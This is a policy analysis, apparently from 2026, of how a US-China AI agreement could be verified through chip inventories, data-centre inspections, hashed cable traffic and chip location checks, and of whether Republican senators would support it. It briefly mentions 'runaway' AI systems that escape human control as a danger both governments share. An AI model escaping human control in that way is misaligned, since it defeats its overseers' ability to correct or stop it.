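*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI compute and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that governments could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

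### Counting chips and watching factories

The United States restricts exports of the best AI chips, so American officials already have a reason to count chips abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an inspection would work and suggests that an international agreement could use the same methods. The owner would give inspectors an inventory with serial numbers and a map of the racks. Inspectors would then check a random sample of chips against the inventory, photograph them and report any discrepancies.

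American prosecutors allege that smugglers have already tried to fake such a count. In 2026 they charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the real servers were already gone, so the conspirators set out dummies with serial-number stickers for the inspectors to find, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test that the machines work.

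They also suggest a check that doesn't require a site visit. Officials would pick a few chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to an American embassy or similar office. A treaty with China could use a neutral office instead.

Portal monitoring worked at Votkinsk because every large shipment left through one gate. AI hardware production is similarly concentrated in a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and one makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. But TSMC is based in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so the United States and China could not simply agree to monitor each other's factories. Monitoring would also have to cover China's own chipmakers.

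Watching factories would not help inspectors find chips that have already left. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They think roughly a million might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search.

Satellites can usually find a data centre that draws at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it needs large cooling equipment. At a tenth of that size, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use a similar amount of power. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site with as many as 100,000 chips if a government deliberately hid them.

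Inspectors under the INF Treaty could have missed any missiles that Moscow left off its list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that national intelligence agencies voluntarily give international nuclear inspectors tips about undeclared sites. AI inspectors would probably need such tips too.

### Chinese inspectors at an American data centre

Suppose the two countries ban any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a reporting threshold the Biden administration used in 2023. The United States has declared a private data centre with 100,000 chips, each of which does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the limit would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days with every chip in use. China wants to know whether a banned run took place there in the past 90 days.

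With rules borrowed from the INF Treaty and from recent proposals, the visit might go like this:

1. China gives 16 hours' notice and names the site after its team lands. It already has the inventory and the rack map, which reveal how much computing the company has and could help a saboteur.
2. American escorts collect the inspectors' phones and cover any equipment that does government work. The inspectors check a sample of serial numbers and test that the chips run. They can see how the company connects and cools its chips, which may be a trade secret.
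3. The company accounts for the 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. It says that 190 million went on answering customers' requests and on small training runs, and that chips stood idle for 16 million. That leaves 10 million unexplained, about a seventh of what a banned run needs. The figures expose how the company divides its computing between research and customers.
4. The inspectors test this account. A device on the outside cables has computed "hashes" of the data entering and leaving the site. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal it. China has received only the hashes. The inspectors pick 3,200 at random, and the company has to produce the matching data.
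5. The company sends the data to a separate computing facility that both governments have vetted. Machines there repeat the recorded work and check that the results match. Model weights, training methods and customers' data could all pass through this facility, so a leak here would do the most damage.
6. The inspectors report the count, the unexplained hours and any mismatches, without having seen the data. The two governments decide whether the evidence shows a violation.

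The hashing device comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). Glass splitters on the cable would let the company see everything China receives, so neither side would have to trust a processor the other controls. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a similar idea, a "Glass Perimeter" around a building. But the device monitors only the cables, so guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying a model out on a disk.

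Nobody could carry out steps 4 and 5 at full scale today. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot on a single rack of chips. Cankaya, one of the hashing device's designers, admits in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that such demonstrations are at an early stage and short of talent and money. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

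Scher and Thiergart also point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If the two countries signed an agreement next year, inspectors could read the company's code or live at the site, as Soviet inspectors lived at Magna. But they would then see much of what steps 4 and 5 would hide. The checks that are ready now are the most intrusive, and less intrusive ones still need years of work.

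Seven sites with 10 million unexplained hours each would together have enough for a banned run, and developers are learning to train one model across several data centres. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained hours across the whole country.

### How many checks, and who judges the results?

If the United States declared 300 large data centres and China could visit ten a year, each site would have about a 3 percent chance of a visit each year. Hash checks would cover far more sites because they need no extra visitors.

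The number of inspections would still be a political choice. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that early in 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year for a complete nuclear test ban, while Washington asked for seven. Both figures were judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not scientific calculations. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

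Daley imagines a technical secretariat, run jointly by the two governments, that would compare records and ask for access when something looked wrong. The INF Treaty had no such body. An AI agreement could also do without one if each government examined the evidence itself. That would avoid the independent inspectorate that sovereigntists dislike most.

Congress could require a yearly report on Chinese compliance, like the one it already receives on arms control. The existing law might not cover an AI agreement, so Congress would probably have to extend it. A training run takes only months, so it could finish before the next report was due. The existing report also covers American conduct, so the president might have to tell Congress, and in effect China, that an American company had broken the rules.

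### How chips differ from missiles

An SS-20 missile was gone once the Soviet Union destroyed it, but a company that has trained a banned model can copy its weights to machines in other countries. Daley cautions that discovering a training run after it has finished provides information but no warning, so the checks would have to work during training. Running a copy for millions of people still takes many chips, which inspectors could watch. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues concede in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a leading model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

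Chips also have permitted and banned uses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which inspectors could tell apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI has no equally accepted physical test. Software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but Ansari notes that researchers haven't systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

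Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code.

Better algorithms are a harder problem because they let developers build an equally capable model with less computing. A computing limit that works this year may be too high next year, and lowering it would mean covering smaller sites, which are the hardest to find. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities by using more computing on each answer, without another training run.

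Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would restrict research on algorithms as well as training, and would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Their draft also bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Such rules would close many loopholes, but questioning American scientists about their ideas would be far more intrusive than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check such limits.

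*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes using warning signs instead of a fixed limit. The two governments would agree on the signs, such as AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and pause certain work when the signs appeared. This deals better with improved algorithms than a fixed limit does, but a foreign inspector would find it much harder to measure how much research an AI system does than to count chips.

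### Could chips replace visitors?

Some checks could work from a distance. An advanced AI chip can prove its identity with a secret key when it replies to a signal from a server at a known place. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal and reply take no more than two milliseconds in total, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald report that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers up to $12.5 million a year.

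Nvidia is developing a way to check the location of AI chips. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported chips.

Inspectors could know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. To let them check, engineers would have to build chips that count their own operations and resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that developing these chips would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough were in use. China would also have to trust chips designed by American companies, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with this approach.

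Remote checks would keep foreigners out of American buildings, but some versions could reduce American sovereignty more than a visit would. Several proposals include a switch that can disable chips, whereas a Soviet inspector at Magna could only report what came through the gate. If an international body could turn off American chips, it would hold the kind of power that John Fonte objects to. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. An agreement could also leave the switch out and use the chips only to gather evidence.

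### What could a private company refuse?

Most large American data centres are privately owned, so the Fourth Amendment would protect them as it protects chemical plants. The exception for closely regulated businesses would probably not help the government. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. The Court also held that when officials demand a hotel's guest records, the owner must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. An AI company could argue that it deserves the same chance before it hands over its computing records.

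Congress could follow its 1998 law on chemical inspections and provide for administrative warrants when an owner refuses inspection. But much of the information in a data centre may belong to other people, which is mostly not a problem at a pesticide plant. The AI developer often rents the building or the machines from a cloud company, and both have customers, who have not necessarily consented to a search just because the owner has. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also forbids many online services from disclosing the contents of customers' communications, with some exceptions. Congress could add another exception, but customers may still have their own constitutional rights.

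A leak could be very expensive for the government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it takes them. If a Chinese inspector stole the weights of a model that had cost billions of dollars to develop, the company might sue Washington for that much. The 1998 law lets chemical companies claim compensation, but Congress did not have to plan for a single secret worth so much when it wrote the law.

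Belfield suggests letting companies have large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight, which would give them a strong reason to agree. But in 1998 Congress refused to let the government impose a similar condition on contractors, so it might reject this one too.

### Who would object this time?

In 1987 American agencies turned against surprise inspections when they considered having Soviet officers inside their own buildings. Intelligence agencies and the Pentagon would have similar reasons to resist Chinese inspectors in data centres. Daley notes that the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and that inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. The Department of Energy, which objected in 1987, runs supercomputers for nuclear weapons research. The FBI would probably have to watch the inspectors.

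The United States could exempt government sites from inspection, but China could claim the same exemption, and a closed military data centre is the obvious place for a secret training run. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI equipment away from sensitive sites where possible. This would make inspections easier to accept, though separating work now done in the same buildings could be expensive.

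Companies would disagree among themselves. AI developers would worry most about their weights and methods, cloud companies about their customers, and chip designers about any device that examined or altered their hardware. Some developers have reasons to want a deal. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They were asking for technology, and agreeing to admit Chinese inspectors would be a much larger step.

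Daley expects these objections to reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Opponents cite that doubt to demand more access, which renews the fear of spying. Something similar happened in 1987, when the agencies narrowed the inspections and conservatives then complained that the Soviets could cheat. AI could make the cycle worse because better analysis would let each side learn more from the data it received. Daley proposes designing checks that separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and letting the inspected country see exactly what information leaves.

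### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons have one narrow purpose, while AI has uses across the economy. They also say that AI is harder to detect and changes faster, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb.

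Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if it is not close. It gives people a vocabulary for rivalry between powers, shows them what has failed before and makes ambitious agreements easier to imagine. Even finding that a nuclear method would not work for AI is useful. Fujimoto and Benz accept most of the differences critics point out but still value the nuclear record, because it is the longest example of hostile powers building agreements they could verify. Uppsala University (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that the less intrusive parts of arms control would be the easiest to apply to AI.

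Daley raises the more basic objection that a country has much less reason to accept limits, however good the inspections are, if it believes a lead in AI could give it a lasting advantage over everyone else. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that it could not escape the other's weapons. Daley therefore treats arms control as a guide to inspection methods but not to whether rivals will want a deal.

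The inspection procedures seem the most useful part to copy. Escorts, random samples, covered equipment and lists of sites would work about as well at a data centre as at a missile base. But while Soviet inspectors could confirm that a missile was gone by watching its destruction, nobody can yet show a rival that a model was never trained.

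## Would Republicans support an AI agreement with China?

Republicans would probably support a narrow agreement to keep powerful AI models away from terrorists if Donald Trump signed it. They would be much less likely to support one that limited American AI or let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. The two governments have so far agreed to very little, so the best evidence is how Republicans have reacted to the talks.

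### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time.

| Meeting | What officials announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on AI safeguards, including how to keep powerful models from non-state actors such as terrorists | What either country would have to do |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents | Which incidents count, and what happens after a warning |
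| Shenzhen, November | By the American account, an understanding that humans should be involved in major military decisions | What counts as involvement, and how either side could check |

After the Beijing meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would be about how to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. But the summit's official results did not include AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft.

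In September, AI was the seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese text has "AI Dialogue". Some people compared the channel for reporting AI incidents to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report. By mid-November, the two governments had still not announced who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

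Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two countries would also share methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November, the day after the meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

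The Chinese government described the meeting in vaguer terms. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", but also omits the military rule. A week later, neither government had explained how the rule would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

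The two governments have announced no limits on AI models, chips or training runs, and no inspections. Even with inspections, the military rule would be very hard to verify, because a government could change a weapon's software after the inspectors left. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

People on each side also think the other is negotiating from weakness. Bessent said in June that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead". Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators believed Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. If both governments expect to get stronger, neither has much reason to accept limits soon.

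### "Robust" or "globalist"?

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that governments had to manage carefully. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" and would not allow it. The quotations are from the White House press pool, as reported in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

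Other outlets reported a different word. The Turkish state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, wrote in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) that Trump opposed "globalist regulation".

The difference matters for sovereigntism. If Trump said "globalist", he objected to rules from international bodies and could sign a bilateral agreement with China without contradicting himself. If he said "robust", he objected to strong regulation from anyone, which would rule out most serious agreements. Either way, he did not seem to think the objection applied to his understanding with Xi, which his Treasury secretary presented the next day as a major achievement of the trip.

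Trump's record at home suggests that he dislikes anything that might slow American companies. In the spring of 2026 he postponed an executive order on AI because he didn't want to "get in the way" of the American lead over China. Less than two weeks later he signed an order that asked companies to share advanced models with the government before release but didn't require them to.

An agreement with China could partly answer this worry because, unlike domestic rules, it would slow Chinese developers as well as American ones, provided that China complied.

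### Republicans who want a deal

Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the talks in May. He told Semafor that the two countries needed to discuss "parameters" so that there would be "some kind of international agreement", since they were the two innovators in the field and both faced threats from it. He clearly endorsed an agreement but did not describe its contents.

Steve Daines of Montana was more enthusiastic about good relations with China than about any limits on AI. In September he praised Trump and Xi for working together constructively and called the relationship "too big to fail", but he also said the United States must keep its lead in AI, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026).

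Cole Salvador is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. After the Beijing summit, he argued that the United States and China should aim for agreements by September on the spread of dangerous models and on acceptable uses of AI. Salvador (2026), in *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support, allies*, admitted that China had not been a trustworthy competitor, but said the United States could check compliance "without blind trust through technical means of verification". He also warned against placing undue burdens on American companies and suggested that Trump might win a Nobel Peace Prize.

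Salvador's condition is close to Reagan's "trust but verify" and gives conservatives a familiar reason to sign. But Salvador did not describe the technical means, and private checks on what chips have computed are not yet ready for large-scale use. A Republican who took his condition seriously could therefore support talks now but refuse for several years to sign a limit on training.

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, relies less on verification. He now runs the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and visited Beijing before the May summit as a self-described sceptic of broad cooperation. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he proposes a "competition floor", under which the two governments would coordinate on the "weaponization" of AI and on "runaway" systems that escape human control. On everything else, the United States would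 compete as hard as it could and tighten its controls on chip exports.

Beall argues that these dangers give the two governments a reason to cooperate even if they do not trust each other. A dangerous system threatens both Beijing and Washington, whether a Chinese or an American company built it. He also thinks the United States has leverage it lacked in 2024, when Biden's officials held AI talks in Geneva that came to nothing. He wrote that his Chinese hosts kept complaining about export controls, which he took as proof that the controls were working.

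His argument is strongest when applied to terrorists, since neither government wants them to have a model that can break into computer systems or help build a biological weapon. It is weaker for weapons that the governments build themselves. Each would like the other to stop but may want the capability for itself, so verification becomes necessary. Runaway AI falls in between, because both governments would want to avoid it, but either might believe that its own engineers could control a risky system.

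As a modest first step, Beall wanted one sentence about shared risk in a joint statement, and an official on each side with the authority to work out the rest. He did not propose letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres, and neither did Salvador, Lankford or Daines.

### Republicans who worry about losing the race

Representative Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana called it a "moral race" that the country must not lose to its "biggest adversary". Both were speaking about export controls at the Hudson Institute in June, according to an article republished by Banks's office, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

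Neither man was discussing an AI agreement, so their remarks don't show that either would oppose one. But one of Mast's arguments would make any limit harder to accept. He said even a six-day lead could matter, because the country in front could find and repair weaknesses in computer systems before the other side could exploit them.

If he is right, very small violations could be dangerous. Nitze could argue that Washington would detect a serious INF violation in time, because a missile force takes years to build. But if a six-day lead matters, inspectors who visited a data centre every few months would be far too slow. Someone who doubts that such short leads are decisive can more easily accept imperfect verification.

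Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* reports that Mast also supported the Chip Security Act's location checks on exported chips, because he thought it made no sense to give China "any capability, any inroad, any advantage in this whatsoever." So he does not oppose verification when Americans do the checking. A reciprocal agreement would make him decide whether to admit Chinese inspectors too, which he has not yet had to do. American conservatives were in the same position with Soviet inspectors until Gorbachev accepted inspections.

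The Heritage Foundation, which criticised several Cold War treaties, also expects little from the talks. Its *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would be about managing tensions and testing commitments. Before the September summit, Heritage advised Trump to avoid strategic concessions.

Republicans who talk about a race with China could still support an agreement. Reagan expanded the American arsenal before he signed the INF Treaty, and Beall describes export controls similarly, as a source of bargaining power. Some Republicans are also tired of hearing about the race. Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, complained in January that people kept talking about winning it and asked "what strategies do we have?"

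### Democrats are divided too

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, sounded more hostile to the talks than Lankford. He told Semafor, "I'm not sure that China is a trustworthy partner", and thought a dialogue would probably lead to intellectual property theft. Andy Kim of New Jersey, a former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. Ron Wyden of Oregon accused Trump in September of "giving away the store to China", though he was talking mainly about trade.

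Former American officials argued the opposite, that talks would help Washington learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Both arguments could be right, since each side could learn something useful from the other.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the clearest request in Congress for a verified agreement. On 23 September she and 16 colleagues wrote to Trump, asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on developing, testing and using advanced models. The letter, published by the committee's Democrats, called for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The summit that followed produced no such agreement.

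Cantwell's language about verification is almost the same as Salvador's. The similarity could help a future treaty, but it could also make Republicans suspicious, because the Democrats' letter asks for "global standards", which sounds more like the regulation that Trump rejected in Shenzhen.

### What the polls asked

Seventy-seven percent of Republican voters supported Trump negotiating AI rules directly with China in a poll published in May 2026 by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Rocco's announcement of the results for the group, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, does not give the sample size. The poll surveyed only Republicans, so it cannot be used to compare the parties.

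Salvador appears to have quoted the same poll, since two of his figures match. He presented it as showing what Americans in general thought, though a survey of Republicans can't show that. He also quoted part of the question, which described a deal to keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Just 9 percent of respondents were against it.

That wording makes it easy to say yes. It names Trump, whom most Republican voters like, and a purpose that hardly anyone could oppose. It doesn't mention any drawback, such as a limit on American companies or Chinese officials in an American building. The poll is therefore good evidence that Republican voters do not object to Trump making an AI deal with Beijing, but very weak evidence about whether they would accept inspections.

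A better poll question would describe the bargain in full, with American inspectors in Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors in American ones. Pollsters could also tell half the respondents that Trump had signed the agreement and the other half that a Democratic president had. Experiments on other peace gestures suggest that the president's party could change the answers a great deal.

Other surveys, all reported by Roll Call, show that people are worried about AI but have not settled on a party to handle it. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University, 80 percent of respondents were concerned about AI. NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March which party would handle AI well. Twenty percent chose the Republicans, 19 percent chose the Democrats, and 33 percent said neither would. In a 2025 RAND survey, only 37 percent called American leadership in AI "critical",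 so the race with China may matter less to the public than to members of Congress. Because opinion is so unsettled, voters would probably follow politicians they trust when judging an agreement.

### Counting to sixty-seven

If Trump submitted an agreement as a treaty, he would need 67 votes with all 100 senators present. A treaty could hardly reach a vote before 3 January 2027, when the senators elected in November 2026 take their seats.

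If every Democrat voted for a treaty, the number of Republican votes needed would be the number of Republican seats minus 33. Republicans held 53 seats after the 2024 elections, so a treaty needed 20 Republican votes. The table compares that Senate with two others in which Republicans hold fewer seats. It counts independents who sit with the Democrats as Democrats. The last two columns show how many Republicans would vote yes if they supported the treaty at the same rate as they supported two earlier treaties.

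| Republican seats | Republican votes needed if every Democrat votes yes | Needed if ten Democrats vote no | Likely yes votes at New START's rate (33%) | At the chemical convention's rate (53%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 20 | 30 | 18 | 28 |
| 50 | 17 | 27 | 17 | 26 |
| 47 | 14 | 24 | 16 | 25 |

In a Senate with 53 Republicans, an agreement that won the same share of Republican votes as New START would fall two votes short, even if no Democrat opposed it. With 50 Republicans, it would just pass. If it won the same share as the Chemical Weapons Convention, it could lose at least eight Democratic votes in any of the three Senates and still pass.

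Both of those treaties came to a vote under Democratic presidents. About nine tenths of Republican senators have usually voted for arms treaties that a Republican president both signed and submitted. If the same share voted for a Trump treaty, he would have about 48 of the Senate's 53 Republicans and would need about 19 Democrats. The outcome would then depend more on Democrats such as Blumenthal than on Republicans such as Banks.

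The old pattern may well not hold for AI. Most of the earlier arms treaties dealt with government weapons, whereas an AI agreement could affect some of the country's most valuable companies. Negotiations can also outlast a presidency, as they did for START I. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so another president might have to win the Senate vote.

Trump could also avoid the two-thirds vote. The understandings of 2026 were political promises that he did not need to submit to the Senate. But a 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States can agree to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could dispute whether an AI model counts as an armament, but Congress would probably have to pass a law anyway before inspectors could enter a private data centre against its owner's wishes.

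An act of Congress needs only a simple majority in each house, although opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 votes. Sovereigntists such as Bolton and Yoo, who prefer the Treaty Clause, might object to this lower threshold. The next president could easily abandon an agreement that rested on Trump's signature alone.

### Terms that could win or lose Republicans

Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists is the easiest purpose to defend, because a Republican senator could vote for it on security grounds without accepting that American companies should slow down. But Chinese developers have increasingly released models whose weights anyone can download, and a government cannot take back a copy that a terrorist already has. A serious agreement might therefore restrict the release of the most capable open models. Many Republicans might like that because it would hit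 Chinese companies hard, but Beijing might refuse for the same reason. Some American companies also publish their weights, and they would object too.

Republicans would find limits on training much harder to accept. Conservatives attacked SALT II as unequal, but even an equal limit on AI could look to them like giving up an advantage, because they believe the United States is ahead. A freeze would preserve the American lead, but China would have little reason to agree to one. Supporters could argue that a slower race would protect Americans from runaway AI systems, but that would persuade only senators who took the danger seriously. Trump might be effective at making this argument, because he is so enthusiastic about AI that his support for a limit would suggest the risk was real.

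Republicans would probably also want to keep export controls. Tighter chip controls or more money for cyber defence could serve as the ratification premium for an AI agreement, as new bombers and submarines did for arms control in the 1970s. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the meeting still went ahead. China may be less accommodating when asked for binding limits, since export controls were the first thing Beall's hosts complained about. If Trump instead relaxed the controls to get an agreement, he would probably lose the support of Banks, Mast and some Democrats.

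Inspections would carry the least political risk if American officials had chosen the sites, could protect secrets during visits and judged the evidence themselves. Warrants and a national security exclusion helped other agreements get through the Senate. But these protections would not fully answer Blumenthal's worry about theft. Semafor reported that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its model Mythos. Companies would be at least as nervous about inspectors from the Chinese government, and Republicans who hear their complaints might see the inspections as helping Chinese intelligence.

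An international agency that could order American developers to stop training, or switch off their chips, would probably lose the most Republican votes. Opponents could object to it over sovereignty as well as over China, and Trump could hardly defend it after his speech in Shenzhen.

Republicans would find it easiest to support an agreement about terrorists and emergency warnings, which might need few inspections or none. An agreement that limited what the two governments could build would need far more checking, and its supporters would have to defend both visits by Chinese inspectors and slower American progress.
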